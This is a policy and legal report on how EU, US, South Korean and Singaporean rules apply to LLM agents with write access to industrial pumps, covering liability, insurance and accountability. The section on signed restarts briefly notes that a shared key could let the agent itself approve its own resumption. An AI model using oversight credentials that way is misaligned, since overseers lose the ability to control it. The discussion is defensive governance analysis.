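The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk AI. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for listed uses such as water supply were due to start. Lawmakers attributed the delay to late standards and slow preparation by national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies shouldn't plan on another extension. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated on 21 October 2026, says the Act will take full effect in 2028.

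The AI Act already requires any plant in the EU that uses an agent to take measures to help its staff understand AI, suited to what they know and how they use it. The July amendment made clear that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

### When is an agent a "safety component"?

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" AI. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways AI can fall into this category. The first covers AI that is a regulated product requiring third-party assessment, or a safety component of such a product. The second covers uses listed in the Act, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Cooling water that circulates inside a factory is almost certainly not part of a public water supply, so the water supply listing is relevant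 only if the pump serves a public supply.

Under the amended definition, AI is a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Union also clarified that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, automation or convenience is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

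Suppose a supplier sells the pump's agent as a tool for cheaper maintenance. That purpose falls outside the definition. But if the agent can stop the only pump that normally supplies a town, its failure could endanger people's health, which would bring it within the definition. The amendment doesn't settle whether to judge that failure with the plant's other protections in place. If those protections count, a standby pump and good interlocks could keep the agent out of the high-risk category. If they don't, many agents with write access to a public water pump would be high-risk.

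The AI Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but aren't necessary for it to function, and gives monitoring of water pressure as an example. On that description alone, an agent that only watches for dangerous pressure could be high-risk while one that runs the pumps is not, which seems backwards. The new rule about dangerous failures probably corrects this, but a court may have to confirm it.

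Official examples give limited help so far. The European Commission counts AI that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres as high-risk, but that is an easy case because the AI's purpose is safety. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's analysis of the Commission's draft guidelines, calls the infrastructure category a narrow gateway because an AI system has to meet several conditions at once. The Commission published these *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* on 19 May 2026, before the amended definition became law. The guidelines state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

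### Duties for high-risk AI

If an agent that runs a public water pump counts as high-risk, the AI Act requires its provider, the company that develops it and supplies it under its own name, to design it to record events automatically and to let people oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it in a safe state. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

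The deployer, here the water company, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it controls the input data, which would include the vibration readings, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also monitor the agent. If it finds a serious risk, it must suspend the agent and inform the provider. Before using high-risk AI at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives.

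The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, but a bearing can be in service for longer than that. If the agent orders the wrong bearing in January and the bearing fails in September, the log showing why the agent chose it may be gone. The plant should therefore keep such records for at least as long as the part is likely to be in service.

A water company that builds its own agent around a bought LLM can be both provider and deployer. It then needs information that only the LLM's supplier has. The July amendment requires a supplier to share documentation, known failure modes and technical access when someone turns its AI system into a high-risk one, but this duty does not apply if the supplier clearly ruled out that use. A separate rule requires a written agreement between the provider and companies that supply models or tools for a high-risk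 system. The water company should therefore read the supplier's terms before it builds anything, because such a restriction could leave it without that information.

### Agents installed before the deadline

If a high-risk AI system is already on the market or in service when the rules start, the AI Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies. A supplier that sells one unit of a pump agent in November 2027 can therefore keep selling units of the same design in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This may include agents at municipal waterworks.

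Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quoted Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, who called the provision "a loophole" and warned that it gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, said a hiring system released before December 2027 could stay outside the Act's rules indefinitely.

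LLM agents may not keep the exemption indefinitely, because their suppliers change them so often. A plant that replaces the agent's model, gives it a new tool and rewrites its instructions has arguably changed the agent's design. It is less clear whether replacing only the model counts. The amendment refers to "significant changes" but does not specify whether they include a new LLM that uses the same four tools, although a new LLM could alter every decision the agent makes. A plant that wants to keep the exemption would also have a reason not to replace an old model with a safer one.

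### Machinery

In July 2026 the EU removed machinery from the products directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The AI Act still determines whether AI in a machine is high-risk, but the technical requirements will come from the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the regulation as now the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. The European Commission must add AI requirements to the regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

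This move leaves a gap for factories. The European Union listed the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect: the design rules for high-risk AI, quality management, the provider's logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. The list omits the article on deployers. A water company using a high-risk agent would have to assign trained overseers and keep logs, but a factory with AI in a machine's safety system might have no equivalent duty. General workplace law still requires employers to provide safe equipment, but it wasn't written to cover AI logs.

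From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require a third-party assessment of safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. It will also require that a machine whose control system has such behaviour not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It is debatable whether a language model that doesn't learn after installation is "self-evolving", but a pump maker would be unwise to put one in a safety function on the assumption that it isn't.

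These duties mainly concern manufacturers, but a plant becomes one if it makes a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the original maker didn't plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires significant new protective measures. Connecting an agent to a pump's existing speed setpoint, within the range the pump's maker allowed, probably doesn't qualify. The change might qualify if the agent could restart the pump while a technician is working nearby and the plant had to redesign the safety controls as a result.

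### Cybersecurity duties

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including PLCs, gateways and agent software sold for use in a plant. From 11 December 2027, makers must design these products securely, handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates for a stated support period. Under the July amendment, high-risk AI that meets the Act's essential requirements is also deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent the two sets of requirements overlap. This spares suppliers some duplicate work, but compliance is little evidence that the agent makes good decisions.

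NIS2 applies to companies that run essential or important services, including drinking water, energy and some manufacturing, such as food, chemicals, vehicles and machinery. It generally leaves out companies with fewer than 50 staff and modest turnover. A covered company must manage the security risks of its networks and suppliers, and its directors must approve and oversee those measures. An agent with write access to a PLC is plainly part of the company's network, even though NIS2 doesn't mention agents like the pump's.

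NIS2 can also cover accidents, and in this respect it suits agents better than rules that deal only with malicious acts. Its definition of an incident includes any event that compromises the availability of a service provided through networked systems, with or without an attacker. If an agent stops a town's water pumps because of a faulty sensor, the water company may have to report it.

### The US, South Korea and Singapore

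In the US, the clearest binding rules come from individual sectors. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid, and a federal regulator approves and enforces them. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover equipment whose failure or misuse would harm the grid's reliable operation within 15 minutes. The pump could be covered if it cooled a large power station and the generator had to shut down soon after the pump stopped.

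NERC's standards are technology-neutral, so they apply to AI agents too, but they rely on a clear distinction between people and programs. People with access to important systems need training and a background check, and they must use extra protections such as multi-factor authentication when they connect remotely. NERC's definition of interactive remote access covers connections made by a person and excludes communication between systems. An agent counts as a program under that definition, even though it chooses its next command much as a remote engineer would.

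US water companies have lighter duties. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computers and automated equipment, and to prepare an emergency plan. They must review both every five years, so an agent installed a month after a review could run for almost five years before the next one. A stricter federal rule requires plants that handle large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals to assess most changes to technology, equipment or procedures before making them. If CW-2 cooled a chemical reactor at such a plant, connecting the agent would very likely count as one of these changes.

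South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI in fields that include energy supply and drinking water. It requires risk management, human oversight and records, mainly from companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it, so the Act may not cover a factory that uses an agent on its own pump.

Singapore has one of the few government frameworks written for agents. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions, make specific people accountable and decide where humans must approve actions. Like the agencies' guidance, it is voluntary.

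### Keeping records and reporting incidents

The laws set different periods for keeping records. The AI Act requires records for high-risk AI to be kept for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation requires certain software-based safety systems to keep data on their safety decisions for one year, and logs of changes to safety software to remain available for five years. NERC requires security event logs for the more important systems to be kept for 90 days, and evidence of compliance to be kept longer. A plant subject to several of these laws may find it simplest to keep records of every action the agent takes for the longest relevant period.

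Reporting deadlines vary even more:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | A significant incident, malicious or not | The company providing the service | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report within a month of that notice |
| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | The product's maker | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, then a final report |
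| AI Act | A serious incident with high-risk AI | Normally the provider | 15 days, or 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| NERC | An attack that compromises or disrupts covered systems | The grid company | One hour after identifying it |

If an agent in a factory stops a healthy pump and spoils a batch, but nobody is hurt and no attacker was involved, the event may meet none of these conditions for reporting. A dangerous command that software blocks may also meet none of them. These events would reveal the most about how often agents go wrong, but the duty to report usually starts only after something much worse.

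### The pump under three sets of facts

For a plant in the EU, the rules work out roughly like this:

| | The agent only opens work orders | The agent changes speed in a factory | The agent changes speed in a public water supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies' advice (voluntary) | Within it | Outside it unless the change is low-risk | Probably outside it |
| AI Act | Staff knowledge; normally not high-risk | Staff knowledge; high-risk only through a machine's safety function | High-risk from December 2027 if it is a safety component |
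| Machinery law | Nothing new | The plant checks for a substantial modification | The plant checks for a substantial modification |
| NIS2 | Depends on sector and size | Depends on sector and size | Applies to most suppliers |

The work-order agent could also become high-risk because of how it assigns work. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists tools for managing workers among the high-risk uses, and the Act itself includes AI that allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits. An agent that sends every CW-2 order to whoever is on shift doesn't do this, but one that chooses technicians by how quickly they finished earlier jobs could become high-risk in December 2027, even if it never controls a machine. A plant can avoid this by letting the maintenance planner assign the work.

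In the factory, the machinery rules matter more than the AI Act. If a separate relay handles dangerous vibration and the agent only trims the speed for efficiency, the agent probably isn't part of a safety function. If the plant removes the relay because the agent seems reliable, the agent takes over a safety function, and both the law and the agencies' advice become much less favourable. Keeping the relay is therefore good engineering and also reduces the legal burden.

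The public water pump is subject to the most legal duties, but even those are limited as of December 2026. NIS2 already applies through national law, while the AI Act's rules on logs and oversight are still a year away. An operator that installs an agent now would have to follow the voluntary advice to get most of the protection that the law will later require.

### What the rules leave out

No rule described here states how much evidence an agent needs before it gets write access. IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for safety functions, but a plant that keeps its agent out of those functions has no comparable target. Neither the AI Act nor NIS2 specifies whether the plant should first run the agent without write access for a week or for two years. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that evaluation methods for agents are still evolving, so a regulator would have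 little basis for setting a number.

Purchases and work orders also get little attention. The safety rules concentrate on equipment that can hurt someone, and the security rules on intruders. Neither deals with an authorised agent that buys the wrong bearing or sends a technician to the wrong pump, even if the mistake stops production for a week.

Another gap is that the Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover agents that plants build for their own use, such as one an engineer assembles from an LLM and a few scripts, because it applies to products that a company puts on the market. Such an agent might not have to meet the Act's requirements even though the PLC and gateway it controls would.

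The EU has begun to recognise agents as a category. In the July amendment, one of the codes for bodies that assess high-risk AI covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". An assessor can now apply for approval to examine agents, but the standards for judging agents are still late.

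## Who is answerable when an agent's action causes harm?

When a machine fails, people use "responsible" for three different things. Responsibility, in the narrow sense, is the task of preventing the failure. Accountability is the duty to explain it. Liability is the legal obligation to pay for the damage.

The person responsible for a decision, the person who must explain it and the party that pays for the harm are often different. Suppose a maintenance manager wrongly postpones a repair to the cooling pump. The manager was responsible for the decision, but the plant manager may have to explain the outage to a regulator. The company normally pays any outsider who is harmed, because most legal systems make employers liable for their employees' carelessness at work. An audit of the kind Nian and colleagues describe can establish who was responsible, but it can't settle who has to pay.

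The pump's agent can't usefully fill any of these roles because it has no money, nobody can discipline it, and its explanations are generated text. CISA and its partners state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, but that statement doesn't specify which humans.

### Assigning the work beforehand

Under the guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, organisations should set out in their policies who is legally accountable for agents and who owns the risk. Four parties inside the plant have responsibilities relating to the pump. The plant owner, acting through a plant manager, decides whether to use the agent at all and pays for the sensors and staff it needs. The agent owner, an employee named in the inventory, looks after the agent's permissions, instructions and tests. The maintenance manager looks after the pump and its sensors, including sensor calibration.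 The shift operator runs the cooling loop.

Three outside companies also have duties. The equipment vendor states the pump's safe speed range and how often its sensor needs calibrating. The integrator, a contractor that connects the agent to the plant, builds and tests the approval gate and the fixed limits. The model provider supplies the LLM and should warn customers about changes to it and known failures.

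Each decision then needs one person who makes it and can later explain it:

| Decision | Who answers for it | Authority they need | Information they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting write access | Plant manager | To refuse, or to pay for more protection | Everything the agent could change, and its results in a read-only trial |
| Setting limits | Maintenance manager | To make the agent less useful | The vendor's safe range and the plant's own tests |
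| Approving a speed change or stop | Shift operator | To refuse without penalty | Current readings, the state of the spare, the likely effect |
| Postponing maintenance | Maintenance manager | To keep the original date | The sensor's last calibration and an independent reading |
| Changing the model | Agent owner | To delay or reject an update | The provider's notice and test results on past cases |
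| Restarting the agent after a halt | Agent owner | To leave it off | Why it halted, what has changed, the operator's report on the plant |

The agent owner doesn't set the limits, because a company will probably judge that person by how much the agent saves. When a decision needs two approvals, each approver should answer for a different fact, or each may rely on the other. For example, before approving stopping a pump that has no spare, the operator could confirm the condition of the pumps and the shift manager could confirm that the factory can do without cooling.

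The plant makes these decisions because the outside companies can't see what is happening there, but it needs their information to decide well. CISA advises owners to negotiate contracts that detail a product's AI features and let the operator control when those features are on. It also wants vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A plant should also ask for the right to stay on a tested model version, so that the agent owner doesn't have to answer for a change they couldn't refuse.

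### Binding a restart to a person

In *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, Fernandez (2026) proposes a way to prove who restarted an agent. If an agent halts because its behaviour has drifted and the problem soon clears, software can resume the work. If the problem persists, the software may not change its own baseline to end the halt, and a registered person must choose to resume, refuse or recalibrate.

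If the pump's agent halts at 02:10, software records the time, the cause, a unique event number, a measure of the drift, and fingerprints of the approved baseline and of the event history. The agent owner adds their identity, decision, reason and scope, such as "read-only until Thursday", and signs both the evidence and these additions with a private key. For important decisions, the plant can require signatures from two or more people.

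Fernandez's main simulation produced 3,812 halts. Software recovered from 2,012 of them, and the other 1,800 ended in a signed decision. In a separate test, the checking program caught all 1,800 attempts to alter, forge or reuse a record. Without the unique event number, the program accepted the same signed decision 1,000 times within its five-minute window.

A script made all 1,800 decisions in the simulation and signed them with the key of a fictional "Alice". Under the default settings, it chose to resume every time. That is a reasonable way to test the cryptography, but it also shows that a signature proves only that someone or something used Alice's key. If the plant keeps that key on a shared control-room computer, a colleague or even the agent could have used it. Fernandez treats stolen keys as outside the design's scope and acknowledges that the record doesn't establish whether the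 signer was entitled to make the decision.

The signature also doesn't prove that the signer understood the situation. The signed record contains only an unreadable fingerprint of the event history. The signed evidence can be false, just as a signed sensor reading can. The record doesn't show whether the signer had time to investigate or felt free to refuse. It can settle who restarted the agent, but not whether restarting it was reasonable.

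### One ruined pump, seven explanations

Suppose a plant has this failure:

1. From June, the vibration sensor on CW-2 drifts low. By November it reads 3 millimetres per second when the true value is 6.5. Its yearly calibration was due in September, but nobody did it.
2. On 3 November the model provider replaces the hosted model that runs the agent. The integrator had left automatic updates on.
3. On 10 November the agent proposes moving a bearing replacement from that Friday to January, because vibration looks normal. The maintenance manager has 30 other requests waiting and approves it in nine seconds.
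4. On 24 November the bearing seizes. The separate vibration trip cuts the power, but too late to save the pump. CW-3 is out for repair, so production stops for two days.

A new pump costs €40,000 and the lost production €200,000. Each party has a defence:

| Party | What they would argue | Which records would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance manager | "The screen showed a healthy pump." | The saved approval screen, the time taken and the number of requests waiting |
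| Agent owner | "Nobody told me the model had changed." | The provider's notices and the log of model versions |
| Shift operator | "Nobody asked me." | Approval records, alarms and shift notes |
| Plant owner | "We bought a system to prevent exactly this." | Sales documents, the risk review and any refused requests for staff |
| Integrator | "It passed its tests, and calibration was the plant's job." | The contract, the test results and the update settings |
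| Model provider | "Our model gave a sensible answer to a false reading." | Replays of the decision with the old and new models |
| Equipment vendor | "The sensor is accurate if calibrated every year." | The manual, calibration records and a laboratory test of the sensor |

The replay would be especially useful if the provider still offers the old model. Suppose an investigator runs the recorded prompt 20 times on each version, and the old model requests a handheld vibration check in 18 runs but the new one in only 6. The update was then probably one cause of the loss, since the old model would probably have requested a check. But that doesn't establish a breach of duty, because the provider may never have promised that a new version would behave like the old one.

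If both models keep the original date when given the true reading of 6.5, the faulty sensor was also a cause. Calibrating the sensor in September would probably have saved the pump, and so would a manager asking for a second measurement. The failure therefore had several necessary causes, so it is more useful to ask which decisions were unreasonable given what each person knew.

On these facts, the missed calibration and the untested update look worse than the hurried approval. That changes if the manager's screen displayed "calibration overdue". The maintenance manager was also responsible for calibration, so the investigator should check whether the manager had asked for a technician and been refused.

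### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the plant generally has to show that another party owed it a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and caused damage that the law compensates. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, says that when an agent attacks another company, showing that it went rogue is unlikely to suffice unless its operator failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, contain or respond to the harm.

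The American judge Learned Hand gave a well-known test of reasonable care in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Failing to take a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a handheld vibration check costs €150 and 2% of postponements without a check end in a €240,000 failure. The expected loss is €4,800, so skipping the check looks careless. Courts rarely have such neat numbers, but the comparison explains why a cheap check is hard to excuse. Voluntary guidance can matter here too, because a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

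If the plant sued a supplier for negligence, its own missed calibration would probably reduce what it could recover. Many countries also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so whether the plant recovers the €200,000 could depend on the contracts.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026). National law still governs these cases, and Micallef Grimaud expects that deciding who is responsible for a malfunction will require complex, case-by-case analysis.

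### Contracts that limit what a vendor pays

Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to a fixed sum or a multiple of the fees, and exclude lost profits or production. If the integrator's contract excludes lost production and caps everything else at one year's fees, €30,000, the plant recovers at most an eighth of its €240,000 loss, even if the integrator is found entirely at fault. If the model provider's contract is with the integrator, the plant has no contractual claim against the provider.

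Courts don't enforce every contractual limit on liability. Many legal systems reject limits for deliberate harm, and some also reject them for gross negligence or personal injury. A business that lost money after signing a clear contract usually has a harder time getting a limit set aside.

The plant could negotiate a higher liability cap for an agent with write access than for one that only reads data. The contract should also state who tests model updates, who must give notice of them and who keeps the old version for replay. If the supplier refuses these terms, the plant can narrow the agent's permissions until it can afford the worst likely loss.

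### The EU's revised product liability rules

Under product liability, unlike negligence, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the revised Product Liability Directive, explicitly treats software as a product. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive covers software supplied as a cloud service and counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

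The directive would not cover the plant's €240,000 loss on the pump, because it gives only natural persons a right to compensation and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

But if the seizing pump throws off a fragment that injures a technician, the technician could claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective agent or sensor. They would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume it, provided it seems likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

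Several other rules would change the arguments in the table:

- A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale, if it came from a software update within the manufacturer's control.
- A contract can't limit what the manufacturer owes the injured person.
- The maintenance manager's hurried approval wouldn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the technician, because another person's contribution doesn't count. Only fault by the technician, or by someone the technician is responsible for, can reduce it.
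- A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer. The directive could therefore cover an agent that the plant built itself, which the Cyber Resilience Act generally leaves out.

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so as of 5 December it doesn't yet apply to any. An injury in the November failure would fall under the older rules. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, a commentary by the law firm Jones Day, warns that a later substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules, so a plant can't assume that an existing agent will stay under the old ones.

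EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many were late in preparing. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five had made no publicly known progress. Ireland still hadn't published a draft on 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although its government said it would meet the deadline. A directive normally creates duties for private companies only through national law, so a technician injured in a late country might have to rely on the old rules, which courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could.

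National laws may also differ in substance. Finland, for example, will continue to hold manufacturers liable for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, while Germany mostly won't hold them liable. In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to bring software and AI under strict product liability. Its consultation runs until 14 January 2027.

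### What insurers cover and exclude

The ruined pump normally falls under the plant's property or machinery insurance. Liability insurance pays when someone else makes a claim, such as an injured visitor suing the plant or the plant suing its integrator. In the US, insurers have begun to exclude AI from liability insurance.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has published optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three. The broadest excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage from the policy's coverage for products and finished work, which an integrator would rely on after leaving the site.

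The pump's agent almost certainly counts as generative AI. The definition in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* covers a learning system, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including text and code. A predictive model that only outputs a bearing's chance of failure is less clear-cut, because an insurer could argue that the number is a response.

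These exclusions can apply even when AI plays a small part. Rosanes explains in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that a contractor who uses AI for one estimate could lose cover for a later claim on that project. Rosanes also reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level filings of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The count doesn't show how many policies contain these exclusions, because one insurer can file the same form in many states. Regulators have mostly allowed such exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report that they approved more than 80% of requests from insurers including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

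An insurance policy without an AI exclusion may cover AI risks by default. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that no leading court case yet shows how judges will interpret the new exclusions. She also expects some insurers to charge more for AI risks instead of excluding them.

A few insurers already sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is much less than a large AI developer's potential liabilities, but more than enough to cover the pump. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from Cowbell, due on 1 January 2027, for small and medium-sized US businesses that use agents. It is designed for agents that exceed their authority, act without a required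 approval or produce inaccurate or unsafe outputs, and it can cover claims for injury and property damage. In the pump failure, the agent stayed within its authority and had the required approval, so a claim would probably have to be based on the inaccurate output.

Records affect whether insurers can price this risk. Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, identifies two basic problems for underwriters: agents leave thin audit trails and don't behave the same way every time. A plant with complete records and a history of tested limits will therefore probably find it easier to get cover. It should ask its insurer in writing whether each policy covers the agent. Stewarts advises particular caution about clauses that exclude a loss whenever AI is anywhere in the chain of causes.

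### Does the nearest person take the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure in an automated system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

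The maintenance manager is in that position. "Manager approved postponement without checking" is true, short and easy to prove, whereas the untested update and the missing calibration take weeks to investigate. A signed approval could make this worse because it proves only the manager's part.

Approvers have real duties, and a manager who ignored a clear warning deserves some blame. If approvers could never be blamed, they would have less reason to read the requests. But this justifies blaming them only for what they could control. An investigator can ask whether the manager had the relevant facts, enough time and real power to refuse. If the screen left out the overdue calibration, whoever designed or accepted the screen bears much of the responsibility. If the manager had 30 requests waiting because the plant owner had cut a planner's job, the owner bears some of the responsibility.

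### Or can nobody be held responsible?

The opposite worry is that no one can be held responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. Their makers can't fully predict what they will do and their operators can't fully control them, so it seems unfair to hold either responsible. The pump failure partly fits this description, because nobody at the model provider chose to make the agent less likely to ask for a handheld check.

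A different problem arises when many people each contribute a little to a harm. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe several agents that together make a mistake in approving a payment or updating a record. Because planning, retrieving information and acting are separate steps and the logs are scattered, nobody can easily tell which component or design choice caused the error. Nian and colleagues point out that such joint behaviour may not form a single chain of responsibility, so an investigator has to reconstruct a network of interactions. Better records help with this problem, but Matthias's would remain even if everyone knew exactly what had happened.

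The usual answer to Matthias is that people can be responsible for taking a risk without predicting the exact result. The plant manager knew that an LLM's behaviour can change and still let it influence maintenance. The philosopher Daniel Tigard denied in a 2021 paper that technology creates a responsibility gap, partly because blame is only one way of holding someone responsible. People can also demand an explanation or a change in behaviour. The law can require compensation without blaming anyone, as strict product liability does. These replies work best when somebody had a real choice about the risk. They work less well for a plant whose vendor switched on an agent in a routine update.

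Naming one person for everything the agent does creates a crumple zone, while sharing the whole outcome among seven parties lets each blame the other six. Making each party answerable for its own decisions instead of the outcome avoids much of both problems. The maintenance manager answers for the postponement and the missed calibration, the agent owner for allowing untested updates, and the plant manager for granting the agent access without the staff to supervise it. Some failures will still come from decisions that nobody thought to assign, and the plant owner should answer for those because the owner could have kept the agent read-only.
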